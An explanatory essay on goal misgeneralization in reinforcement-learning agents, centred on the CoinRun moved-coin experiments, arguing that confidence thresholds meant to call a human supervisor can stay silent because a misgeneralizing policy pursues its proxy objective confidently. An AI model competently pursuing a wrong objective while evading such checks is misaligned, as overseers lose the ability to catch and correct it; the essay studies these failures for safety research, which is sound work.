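# Why goal misgeneralization shows up as confident behavior rather than uncertainty

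## Goal misgeneralization and confidence thresholds

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI system keeps its skills in a new environment but applies them to the wrong objective. It can happen even when the training reward is faultless, because the training situations never separate what the designers want from something else that earns the same reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists it among the ways a model can become misaligned, that is, acquire goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. The report lists goal misspecification separately, as the case where the goal a developer or user gives the system poorly reflects what they intended.

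Confidence thresholds are a general safeguard against machine error. Many models give each possible answer or action a probability, and a designer can have the system stop and call a person whenever the highest probability is low. Whether this can also catch goal misgeneralization depends on what the probability measures, and a simple video game shows the difficulty.

### CoinRun and the moved coin

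Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the game CoinRun to measure how well agents perform on levels they have not seen. The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Fixed and moving obstacles lie between them, and touching one kills the character. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin. A level ends when the character dies, when it collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. A program generates each level from a numeric seed, so the supply of new levels is practically endless.

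*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a suite of games that includes CoinRun. At every step in these games, the agent receives a 64-by-64-pixel color image and picks one of 15 actions. The agent's policy is the trained rule that maps what it observes to probabilities over these actions. After each action, the game returns a number called the reward, and reinforcement learning is the family of training methods that adjust the policy to collect more reward.

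*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment that made CoinRun a standard example. In this version of the game, the agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. During training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. During testing, it is at a random spot that the agent can reach. The agent, which has not trained on such levels, generally runs past the coin to the end of the level.

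The designers want the agent to reach the coin, so that is the intended objective. Reaching the right-hand end is a proxy objective, meaning a different objective that earns the same reward in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) calls a level "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended objective, and "distinguishing" otherwise. On a non-distinguishing level, the reward gives no signal against pursuing the proxy, however long training goes on. When the coin is always at the right-hand end, every training level is non-distinguishing.

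Even when the coin is moved, the two objectives can lead to the same outcome, because an agent heading right may hit the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues computed a base rate for this using an agent that could not see the coin. Another proxy, "go to the tall wall", also fits the training levels as well as "reach the right-hand end" does.

### Competent failure and plain failure

Langosco and colleagues say goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent meets an environment unlike the one it trained in and earns low reward because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward. This definition concerns behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) likewise doesn't require the agent to have an internal representation of a goal or a "desire" to pursue one. Calling the right-hand end an agent's objective therefore describes where the agent goes.

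In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent flounders. Langosco and colleagues illustrate this in their conference slides by changing the contrast of a CoinRun agent's input images. Shah and colleagues show both kinds of failure in a single agent, which had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert bot through a three-dimensional world full of obstacles. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot skillfully and repeatedly incurred penalties, although it could observe its past reward. The stuck agent did much less harm, since standing still brings little penalty in that world.

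Unlike Langosco and colleagues, Shah and colleagues require the agent to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little extra tuning would let it do the task well. In CoinRun, an agent that is unable to jump up to a moved coin therefore has a capability failure on that level, whatever its objective.

Langosco and colleagues also turn the distinction into a calculation. They compare two explanations for the path an agent followed, one in which it came from some agent pursuing some goal and one in which it came from an arbitrary rule linking observations to actions. If the first makes the path more probable and the reward is still low, the case counts as goal misgeneralization. They tested this on paths they had constructed themselves in a small grid world. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the wrong square was goal-directed, the same as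 for a path to the right square. A path built to imitate capability failure got 0.07. They concede that the computation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. Still, the result fits the intuition that a misgeneralizing agent looks as purposeful as a correct one, and that an observer has to know where the coin is to see that anything has gone wrong.

### From logits to confidence

Purposeful behavior and a confident policy are not quite the same thing, so it is worth going through how a network arrives at its probabilities. For each possible action the network first computes a score, called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits *z* into probabilities *p*:

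$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Each logit becomes an exponential, and each exponential becomes a share of the total. Confidence is the largest of these probabilities, the one that belongs to the most likely action. Entropy summarizes the whole distribution:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

It is zero when one action has all the probability and greatest when all actions are equally likely. Low entropy therefore means high confidence.

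Suppose an agent stands beneath a moved coin and has only three actions: run right, jump, or go left. Jumping gets the coin, and running right leads to the wall at the end of the level. One policy gives these actions the logits 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The policy's confidence, its highest probability, is therefore 93.6%, and its entropy is 0.40 bits out of a possible 1.58 for three actions. Another policy gives the logits 1, 1 and 0. Running right and jumping get 42% each and going left gets 16%, so this policy hedges between the wall and the coin, and its entropy is 1.47 bits. The two policies could still have behaved identically on every training level, where the coin is at the wall.

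Only the gaps between logits matter, so adding 10 to all three changes nothing. Doubling the first policy's logits to 8, 2 and 0 widens the gaps and raises its confidence from 93.6% to 99.7%, without changing the order of the actions. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trace many confident errors to this fast-growing exponential. They fed random noise to a network trained to recognize handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. High confidence alone is therefore poor evidence that an input resembles the training data.

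Another problem for agents is that the confidence formula uses probabilities over actions, not objectives. If running right and jumping right both bring the character closer to the wall, a policy may split its probability between them and have low confidence even though no objectives conflict. Randomness in the correct answers can also lower confidence, which is different from having two objectives that fit the data. A policy can also be nearly certain of its next action in a situation where the two objectives call for different actions.

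### The threshold as a safeguard

A confidence threshold is a rule that makes the system abstain or ask for help when its confidence falls below a set value. *Igeood* (2022), a paper on detecting inputs unlike the training data, describes the basic version, which flags an input if its highest softmax probability is at or below a cutoff. Raising the cutoff catches more errors but also produces more false alarms.

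The natural way to choose an agent's confidence cutoff is to look at how confident it was in training. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) did this for CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They ran a trained agent on ordinary levels, recorded the probability of its most likely action at every step, and used percentiles of those values as cutoffs. With the cutoff at the 20th percentile, the agent asks for help whenever its confidence is lower than it was on four fifths of the recorded steps, and a supervisor supplies the action.

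Evidence supports the approach. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that confidence, though misleading in absolute terms, tends to be lower on errors and unfamiliar inputs than on correct answers to familiar ones. They measured the separation as the chance that a randomly drawn familiar example gets a higher confidence than a randomly drawn unfamiliar one, so guessing would score 50%. An image classifier scored 95% when the unfamiliar examples were photographs from a different collection. The separation was much worse when the new inputs resembled the old. For a network trained to label parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal*, it fell to 61% on text from weblogs, where the network's average confidence was 93%. A CoinRun level with a moved coin seems closer to the weblog case, because the walls, obstacles and scenery are unchanged and only a few pixels have moved.

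### The puzzle and a proposed answer

Nothing in the agent's training settled whether the coin or the wall was what counted. A reasoner who had kept both possibilities in mind would notice the conflict now that the two are in different places, and perhaps ask. Trinh and colleagues began from a similar expectation, that an agent in an unfamiliar situation would be unsure what to do and that its action probabilities would show it. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to seek one object in a maze and then offered them pairs of objects, a choice the training objective did not constrain. The agents' preferences were largely coherent, contrary to what the paper describes as a naive expectation that agents outside their training distribution will act erratically.

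The proposed answer has three steps. First, a policy that heads for the coin and a policy that heads for the wall earn the same reward on every training level, so the training data don't favor either one. Second, training still produces a single policy, which will act decisively or indecisively when the coin is elsewhere, whether or not the data bear on that case. Shah and colleagues attribute the outcome to inductive bias, the tendency of a model and its training method to prefer some solutions among those that fit the data, and to chance effects such as the random numbers from which training starts. Third, the confidence score is computed only from the policy that training produced. If that policy heads for the wall, the score measures how decisively it picks its next action. The policy that would have gone for the coin does not affect the score, even if training nearly produced it instead.

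The first step is nearly true by definition, given how Langosco and colleagues built their training levels. The other two are more likely to be wrong. Training could in principle produce a policy that hedges, like the one above with logits 1, 1 and 0, because the reward on ordinary levels does not rule it out. Even a policy that is confident throughout training may become less confident on images it did not receive in training, as Hendrycks and Gimpel's classifiers often did.

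In its strong form, the account predicts that confidence thresholds never fire on a misgeneralizing agent, because it pursues the wrong objective with full confidence throughout. The three steps do not support a prediction this strong. They explain why the score need not fall when the objectives conflict, but do not show that it cannot fall for some other reason. Percentile thresholds also make the strong form look doubtful, since a cutoff at the 20th percentile fires by construction on about a fifth of ordinary training steps. Running Trinh and colleagues' agent through levels with a moved coin tests the strong form directly and could refute it. Where the agent asks for help matters as much as whether it asks, because a request that comes after the character has jumped over the coin is no longer much of a safeguard.

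## Noisy labels and disagreeing hypotheses as two reasons to abstain

Confidence thresholds are older than deep learning. They come from pattern recognition, where a system passed inputs it could not classify confidently to a person or a slower procedure. The typical hard case was an input that does not determine its label, such as a smudged digit. With a moved coin, the image is clear, but the training data do not determine what the policy should do. Distinguishing these cases with probability theory requires more information than a single policy's action probabilities contain.

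### Label noise and Chow's rule

Label noise is randomness in the correct answers, so the same input can have different labels. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) trace this randomness to measurement errors, chance in physical quantities, and inputs that leave out something relevant in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Suppose that 60% of all past cases with the same input had label A and 40% had label B. The best strategy is then always to answer A, and it will be wrong 40% of the time however many more cases anyone collects.

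A good model reports the 60%. In ordinary training, the penalty for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the label that occurred. If the model gives A the probability *q*, its average penalty is

$$-0.6\log_2 q - 0.4\log_2(1-q)$$

The average penalty is lowest at *q* = 0.6, where it is 0.97 bits. Reporting 0.99 would raise it to 2.67 bits, because four cases in ten are B and each would incur a heavy penalty. Statisticians call a penalty strictly proper if, as here, only the true probabilities minimize its average.

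Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, showed that the best way to handle uncertain cases is to reject a case whenever its highest label probability falls below a fixed threshold. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a call for help carries a penalty of *c*. Giving the most likely label, whose probability is *p*, carries an expected penalty of 1 − *p*, so calling for help is better whenever *p* is below 1 − *c*. A threshold of 0.9 therefore suits a designer who thinks a call is a tenth as bad as an error. On the noisy input, the model's highest probability is 0.6, so it calls for help, which reduces the expected penalty from 0.4 to 0.1. No other rule with the same error rate rejects fewer cases. This guarantee holds only for the true probabilities, and when a model's estimates are off, a separate threshold for each label can do better.

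The threshold works for noisy labels because training lowers the model's confidence to the right level. Each B label in the data adds to the penalty for a model that is too sure of A. CoinRun training never includes a level with a moved coin, so nothing comparable corrects the policy's confidence on such levels.

### Version space and region of disagreement

The version space is the set of hypotheses (objectives or policies) that fit all the training data. The region of disagreement is the set of inputs on which those hypotheses give different answers, and a conflict input is any input in that region.

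Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give an example with program code. A human engineer labels snippets of code as correct or incorrect without making any mistakes, and a model learns to predict the labels. "Predict whether the code is correct" and "predict what the engineer would answer" both fit the data perfectly. They give different predictions for code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice, so such code is in the region of disagreement even though whether it works is not random.

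In CoinRun, the version space contains at least "reach the coin", "reach the right-hand end" and "go to the tall wall". A level with a moved coin usually produces conflict inputs, but not at every step. While the coin is still ahead, a policy that seeks the coin and one that seeks the wall may both run right. They disagree only where the character has to jump for the coin or turn back to it. A score computed one action at a time can therefore detect the conflict only at those steps, and may miss it even there.

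Noise and disagreement can occur separately. No rule that always gives the same answer fits the input with 60% A labels, but a hypothesis that gives A a probability of 0.6 fits it well. With enough data, all the surviving hypotheses will give A a probability of about 0.6, so they agree even though the labels are noisy. When the coin is moved, each hypothesis puts nearly all its probability on one answer, but the hypotheses differ on which answer that is.

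The size of the region of disagreement depends on which hypotheses the system considers. If it considers every conceivable hypothesis, then for any new input, some hypotheses that fit all the training data will disagree. A system that abstains on every disagreement would then abstain on every new input, so such algorithms need a restricted set of hypotheses.

### Splitting the entropy

Suppose the character has just jumped over a moved coin, so that the coin is on its left and the wall is on its right, and left and right are the only actions. A policy that heads for the wall gives "right" a probability of 0.99, while one that heads for the coin gives "left" the same probability. Each policy has an entropy of about 0.08 bits. Someone who thinks the two objectives are equally likely can average the policies, which gives each action a probability of 0.5. The mixture has an entropy of 1 bit,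 the maximum for two actions.

The other 0.92 bits come from disagreement. Wimmer and colleagues set out the standard formula:

$$H\Big(\sum_m w_m\,p_m\Big) \;=\; \sum_m w_m\,H(p_m) \;+\; I(Y;\Theta)$$

The distribution *p*ₘ contains the probabilities that hypothesis *m* gives to the possible answers, and *w*ₘ is the weight of that hypothesis. The left side is the entropy of the averaged distribution. The right side is the average entropy of the individual distributions plus the mutual information between the answer *Y* and the hypothesis Θ, which is the average amount by which learning the true hypothesis would reduce uncertainty about the answer. For the coin, the values are 1 = 0.08 + 0.92. For the noisy input, where all hypotheses give A a probability of 0.6, they are 0.97 = 0.97 + 0. The totals are almost the same, and a threshold of 0.9 on the averaged probabilities would lead to abstention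 in both cases, but the uncertainty comes mostly from disagreement between hypotheses in the first case and entirely from noise in the second.

Researchers usually call the average entropy aleatoric uncertainty (uncertainty due to chance) and the mutual information epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge). In an ensemble, several models are trained separately on the same task, and each model counts as one equally weighted hypothesis.

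For a single policy, the formula has only one hypothesis, with a weight of 1, so the entropy of the average is the policy's own entropy and the mutual information is zero. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) likewise assigns an epistemic uncertainty of 0 to any learner with just one predictive distribution, because such a learner "pretends to have precise knowledge" of that distribution. The wall-seeking policy therefore has an entropy of 0.08 bits and a confidence of 99%. The missing 0.92 bits depend on how it compares with the coin-seeking policy, so nobody can compute them from one policy's outputs.

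A single network can still split its probability between actions, like the earlier policy with logits 1, 1 and 0. If it gave each direction 50%, it would trigger the threshold. Its output wouldn't show whether two objectives were in conflict, but that would hardly matter for a safeguard that only has to call a person.

### When the prior has already decided

A Bayesian learner averages over hypotheses. It starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis and reweights the hypotheses by how well they predicted the data. After training, the odds between two hypotheses are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to the data. On an ordinary CoinRun level, the wall hypothesis and the coin hypothesis predict the same thing, so the ratio is 1, and even a million such levels leave the odds unchanged.

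If the learner began with odds of 999 to 1 for the wall, it would give "right" a probability of 0.999 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.989 when the coin moves, almost the same as the 0.99 from the wall-seeking policy alone. The same calculation for other prior odds gives the following figures, with an average entropy of 0.08 bits in every row.

| Prior odds, wall to coin | Probability of "right" | Entropy of the average (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
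|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.892 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| 99 to 1 | 0.980 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 999 to 1 | 0.989 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the learner abstains at even odds and at 9 to 1, but not once the odds pass about 10 to 1. Averaging therefore helps only if the rival hypotheses keep a fair amount of weight. A learner at 999 to 1 started out nearly sure that the goal was the wall, perhaps because "run right" is a simpler rule. No training level gave it a reason to change, so its confidence isn't a malfunction. Expecting a careful reasoner to notice the conflict and ask assumes that its prior gave the rival hypotheses enough weight.

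*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves with a small example that more training data can leave uncertainty about an untested input unchanged. A hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, determines the correct label at that input. All the training examples come from a different input, where the labels are random and independent of the bit. The uncertainty about the untested input's label is 1 bit, all of it mutual information between the label and the hidden bit, and it stays at 1 bit however many examples come from the other input. A single labeled example from the untested input removes it.

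Young also analyzes a noisy version, in which the label at the untested input sometimes differs from the hidden bit. If they differ 1% of the time, the mutual information is 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 bits, as in the coin example. One example from the untested input then shifts the odds from even to 99 to 1 in favor of one value of the bit, which leaves 0.06 bits of disagreement, as in the third row of the table.

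The source of the examples is what counts. Young shows that if conflict cases make up a fraction η of *n* training examples, the training set does almost nothing to settle the matter unless η is at least about 1/*n*, roughly the rate at which one would expect a single such case. More ordinary data may even make things worse. In a variant with continuous functions in place of the two inputs, Young proves that additional ordinary examples increase the mutual information.

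### Goal-environment ambiguity

A reinforcement learner gets rewards instead of labels, so a tie between objectives needs its own definition. Friedl and colleagues say that a training environment is ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same set of optimal policies in every training situation. With *S* for the set of training situations, *U* for the training objective and *Ũ* for its rival, the condition is

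$$\Pi^*_\sigma(U) = \Pi^*_\sigma(\tilde U) \quad \text{for every } \sigma \in S$$

where Π\* is the set of optimal policies. Friedl and colleagues call this goal-environment ambiguity. Because the definition compares policies and not rewards, an objective that pays 10 for the coin can tie with one that pays 3 for touching the wall. It is a little stricter than Abdel Sadek and colleagues' notion of a non-distinguishing level, which allows the intended objective to have optimal policies that the proxy lacks. Langosco and colleagues point out that a similar problem was already well known in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program tries to infer a reward function from behavior and the behavior may fit several.

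Friedl and colleagues derive an impossibility result from this definition and two assumptions. First, the rival diverges substantially from the training objective, meaning that in some situation every policy that is optimal for the rival does very badly by the training objective. Second, the training method may output any agent that is optimal in all the training situations. Under these assumptions, the method may output an agent that misgeneralizes. One such agent is optimal for the rival everywhere. Because of the tie, it is also optimal for the training objective in every training situation, so the method may output it. Outside training, it competently pursues the rival.

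The lemma shows only that such an agent may result, not how probable it is, and the inductive bias of real training methods favors some tied agents over others. The lemma also doesn't establish that the agent will be confident, since an agent that hesitates when the coin is moved can also be optimal on every ordinary level. If trained agents are nevertheless mostly decisive, the explanation must lie in how training selects among the tied agents.

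### The dispute over the two kinds of uncertainty

The split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty has drawn a lot of criticism recently, some of it aimed at the formula. Wimmer and colleagues argue that mutual information measures conflict rather than ignorance. They consider a learner that finds every probability between 0 and 1 equally plausible for a yes-or-no question. It seems to know nothing, yet its mutual information is only 0.28 bits, and the other 0.72 bits are counted as chance. A learner that has narrowed the possibilities to "certainly yes" and "certainly no", and finds them equally plausible, gets the full 1 bit, although it knows more. This is a fair objection to mutual information as a general measure of ignorance, but it has less force for the moved coin, where conflict is what we want to detect.

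Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, use the same two-sided belief to show that the field has no common definition of epistemic uncertainty. The uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement among the remaining models, but close to zero if it means the number of remaining models, since only two are left. A third group of researchers defines it as distance from the training data, so it depends on how many similar examples the learner has seen. By that definition, a CoinRun level with a moved coin might count as familiar, because only a few pixels have changed.

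Kirchhof and colleagues also raise an empirical objection, citing experiments by Mucsányi and others in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. The aleatoric estimates detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as the epistemic ones, though in theory that is what epistemic estimates are for. This is mildly good news for confidence thresholds, because a score that in theory reflects only noise may also drop when the input is unfamiliar.

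Young objects to the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. *JUCAL* (2026), for example, treats label noise as a source of aleatoric uncertainty and expects epistemic uncertainty to shrink as training data accumulate. Uncertainty about a moved coin fits neither description, since it isn't due to chance and no amount of ordinary data reduces it. Young proposes a third category for uncertainty that only a different source of data can remove. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) similarly complain that people read mutual information as the uncertainty that unlimited data would eliminate, when it is only an estimate of that quantity and can be far off. In the coin example, the mutual information is 0.92 bits, but unlimited ordinary levels would eliminate none of it.

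Bickford Smith and colleagues would start from the decision instead. They would assign a loss to each mistake, find the action with the lowest expected loss under the model's beliefs, and use that expected loss as the measure of uncertainty. With logarithmic loss, this measure is entropy. If every wrong answer has a loss of 1, it is one minus the confidence, which is the quantity in Chow's rule.

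In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) reply that the rival measures do not contradict one another, because each follows from a choice of penalty. They ask how improbable a model's own predictions are under the true probabilities and show that, for the logarithmic penalty, the average splits into three parts. These are the average entropy and the mutual information from the formula above, and a bias term, which is the gap between the averaged prediction and the truth. They also report that Sale and others defend the division itself and blame its troubles on the limits of current mathematical frameworks. Even Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the two terms remain useful, for instance in choosing which data to collect, if authors define what they mean by them.

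The bias term matters most for a learner with a strong prior. Suppose the coin-seeking policy is correct, so "left" should have probability 0.99. The learner with prior odds of 999 to 1 for the wall then has a total uncertainty of 0.09 bits and a bias of about 6.5 bits. A designer can compute the uncertainty from the model alone, but needs to know the right answer to compute the bias.

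## How training settles on one objective and makes the policy confident

Unlike the Bayesian learner, a neural network starts with random weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its outputs, rather than explicit odds on the wall and the coin. Training changes these weights a little at a time. This selects one of the many policies that fit the data and sharpens it, pushing the probability of its preferred action towards 1. Selection and sharpening overlap in time, but they affect a confidence threshold differently. Sharpening tends to raise confidence on all inputs, while selection determines how far confidence on a conflict input falls below confidence on training inputs.

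### Simple features and dense proxies

Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization requires a proxy for the intended objective and training levels that vary enough for the agent to learn robust skills. They consider both conditions common, so the outcome depends mostly on inductive bias. They expect the proxies that agents learn to use simpler features than the intended objective, or to be denser, meaning they give feedback more often. The coin gives a reward only once, at the end of a level, whereas an agent can make progress to the right at almost every step. They compare this to evolution, which selects for genetic fitness but has produced humans who care more about food and love than about their number of descendants.

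Experiments with image classifiers isolate the effect of simplicity. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which several features each predict the label perfectly. They rated a feature as simpler if a boundary with fewer straight pieces could separate the classes using that feature. In one dataset, each image joins a handwritten digit to a photograph. One class always shows a zero with a car and the other always shows a one with a truck, so a network could learn to use the digit, the vehicle or both.

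To test which it had learned, the researchers replaced the vehicles at random, so that many digits appeared with the wrong vehicle. The network's logits stayed essentially the same. When they randomized the digits instead, the network did no better than chance. An image of a zero with a truck is a conflict input, like a level with a moved coin, and the network was as confident on such images as on ordinary ones. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues argue that a network should be highly confident only when all the predictive features agree.

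The networks could prefer a simpler feature even when it predicted the labels less accurately. In another dataset from the same study, they relied on the simplest feature, which could predict at most 95% of the labels, even though the complex features could predict all of them.

These results come from unusually clear-cut data. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers had demonstrated extreme simplicity bias on semi-synthetic datasets because features are easier to define there. The paper defines the bias rigorously and establishes it for networks with one hidden layer. A digit is far easier to recognize than a truck, but it isn't obvious that running right is simpler than heading for a coin by a similar margin.

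*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) explains the preference by treating learning as data compression. The best hypothesis has the shortest total description, counting both the hypothesis and whatever it leaves unexplained in the data. As data accumulate, a learner may switch from a simple shortcut to a complex feature, but only if the complex feature explains enough extra data to offset its longer description. When the coin is always at the wall, the coin explains nothing extra, so the learner should keep the simpler objective however many ordinary levels there are.

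Other recent theory concerns the order in which networks learn features, which matters because a feature learned early can stop a network from learning another. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic training method, adjusts the weights using a few examples at a time. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyzes a task in which the label depends on whether two inputs match, and adds a simple shortcut that also correlates with the label. With the shortcut present, the network can no longer learn the matching rule from an amount of data that would otherwise be enough. A theorem in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition under which a very wide network learns the shortcut faster than the intended feature early in training.

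### Gradient starvation

Training reduces the average penalty, or loss, and the gradient gives the change in the weights that reduces it fastest. With two possible labels, each example pulls on the weights in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. At the start, *p* and the pull are both about 0.5. Once *p* reaches 0.9999, the pull is 0.0001, or 5,000 times weaker, whichever feature raised *p*. If a network quickly learns to run right and that gives the correct answer on every example, there is almost no pull left for it to learn what a coin looks like.

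*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation". In one of its experiments, a classifier trained on brightened pictures of dogs and darkened pictures of cats. Brightness alone separated the two animals, which hindered the classifier from learning other features.

A very small change in the data can trigger starvation. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network used both the horizontal and the vertical position. When the groups were shifted slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, it used only the horizontal position. Longer training, several common forms of regularization and a different optimizer did not make it use the vertical position again.

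Pezeshki and colleagues also proved a version of the effect for a simplified, nearly linear network with two features whose learning is coupled. In that network, strengthening the stronger feature lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one. They illustrate the problem with a thought experiment about a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network can fit the book by learning chess or by following the arrows. Once it follows the arrows, the loss is zero, so training doesn't push it to learn more. They accept that the network learns the arrows but are concerned that it fails to learn chess as well.

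Another of their experiments directly measured the confidence of networks trained to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The digits were red or green, and the color agreed with the label in 80% or 90% of the training images, depending on the batch, but in only 10% of the test images. An ordinary network got 23.7% of the test images right. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the color, its accuracy was 9.4% and the entropy of its predictions was 0.00. The training data did not justify such certainty, since the color had been wrong on at least a tenth of the training images.

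Pezeshki and colleagues trained another network with an added penalty on large logits. It too learned the color cue and scored 9.4% on the images without digits, but its entropy there was 0.41. On the full test images it scored about 68%, because the shapes of the digits could now outweigh the color. They tuned the penalty on the test images, so the result doesn't show that designers could fix an unknown proxy this way. It does suggest that sharpening and selection interact, because if the logits stay small, the training examples keep influencing the weights and the network can learn another feature.

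Brown and Young found a similar effect in maze agents they trained to seek one object and then another. When the second object shared a color or shape with the first, the agents came to value its new feature much less than they would have otherwise.

### Why the loss keeps rewarding certainty

Starvation helps explain why a network may learn only one of two features, but the loss on clean data explains why the network becomes so sure of its answers. On the noisy input with 60% A labels, the average penalty was lowest at a probability of 0.6, which takes a logit of only 0.4. If every label is A, the penalty is lowest at a probability of 1. No finite logit produces that probability, so a larger logit always lowers the penalty a little.

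The same is true of a whole dataset if it is separable, meaning that some setting of the weights gets every training label right. Doubling those weights doubles every logit and so lowers every penalty. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where this leads for linear models. After *t* steps of gradient descent, the weights are

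$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t)$$

Here *ŵ* is a fixed vector and *ρ* is a remainder that grows much more slowly, if at all. The weights therefore grow without limit, though only logarithmically, while their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin solution, which makes the smallest training logit as large as possible for a given size of the weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also describes the weights in late training as mostly growing and only slowly rotating.

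If the final direction gives a new input the wrong label, the logit for that label also keeps growing, and so does the penalty. Soudry and colleagues saw this pattern in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories. The network did not train on the validation images in the table.

| Measure | After 50 passes through the data | After 4,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Size of last-layer weights | 13.6 | 27.5 |
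| Training error | 4% | 0% |
| Validation error | 12.4% | 8.9% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 1.18 |

The network made fewer mistakes on the validation images, but its total penalty was much larger. Dividing the loss by the error rate gives an upper limit on the average penalty per mistake, which rises from 4.2 to 13.3. A penalty of 13.3 corresponds to giving the correct category a probability of about two in a million. Soudry and colleagues say that the rising loss doesn't mean the model is getting worse. That is fair if only accuracy matters, but the model does get worse for anyone who relies on its confidence to catch the remaining mistakes.

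The theorem covers linear models and extends to deep networks only in special cases, such as training a single layer while the others stay fixed. Label noise stops the weights from growing indefinitely, because data with contradictory labels are not separable. Weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and early stopping also keep the weights finite. We should therefore expect sharpening to go furthest with clean data and long training.

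### A model with two features

A toy model shows how selection and sharpening combine. Suppose an agent can only go left or right. The proxy feature is +*a* when the wall is on the right and −*a* when it is on the left, and the intended feature is +*b* or −*b* according to the coin's position in the same way. The sizes *a* and *b* represent how strongly each feature shows up in the input. In training, the wall and the coin are always on the same side, and the correct action is to go to that side.

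The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a logit for going right. Its weights start at zero. Each training example then pushes them in the same direction, (*a*, *b*), so after any amount of training they equal *c* times (*a*, *b*) for some growing number *c*. The logit for the correct action in training is *c*(*a*² + *b*²), to which the wall contributes *ca*² and the coin *cb*². On a conflict input, the two contributions have opposite signs, so

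$$\text{conflict logit} = \frac{a^2-b^2}{a^2+b^2}\times\text{training logit}$$

With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, the wall contributes 80% of the training logit and the coin 20%, so the conflict logit is 60% of the training logit. A training confidence of 0.9999 corresponds to a logit of 9.21. The conflict logit is then 5.53, so the policy goes to the wall with a confidence of 0.996. The table compares other cases at the same training confidence, using one threshold fixed at 0.99 and another set at a percentile of the training confidences.

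| Features | Conflict logit as share of training logit | Confidence on conflict input | Fixed threshold | Percentile threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = *b* | 0 | 0.5 | Fires | Fires |
| *a* = 1.1, *b* = 1 | 0.095 | 0.71 | Fires | Fires |
| *a* = 2, *b* = 1 | 0.6 | 0.996 | Silent | Fires |
| Intended feature ignored | 1 | 0.9999 | Silent | Silent |

The percentile threshold does better because this model's confidence is 0.9999 on every training input. The threshold is therefore 0.9999 at any percentile, and any lower confidence triggers it.

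More training raises the confidence on conflict inputs in every row except the first. With *a* = 1.1 and *b* = 1, it rises from 0.71 to 0.99 when the training logit reaches 50. However, the logit grows only logarithmically. With a step size of 1, the model takes about 4,500 steps to reach a training confidence of 0.9999 and about 2 × 10²¹ to reach a logit of 50, though larger steps or feature values would reduce these numbers. Sharpening also leaves the order of the confidences unchanged. It can push a conflict input's confidence above a fixed threshold, but a percentile threshold rises with the training confidence and still flags the input.

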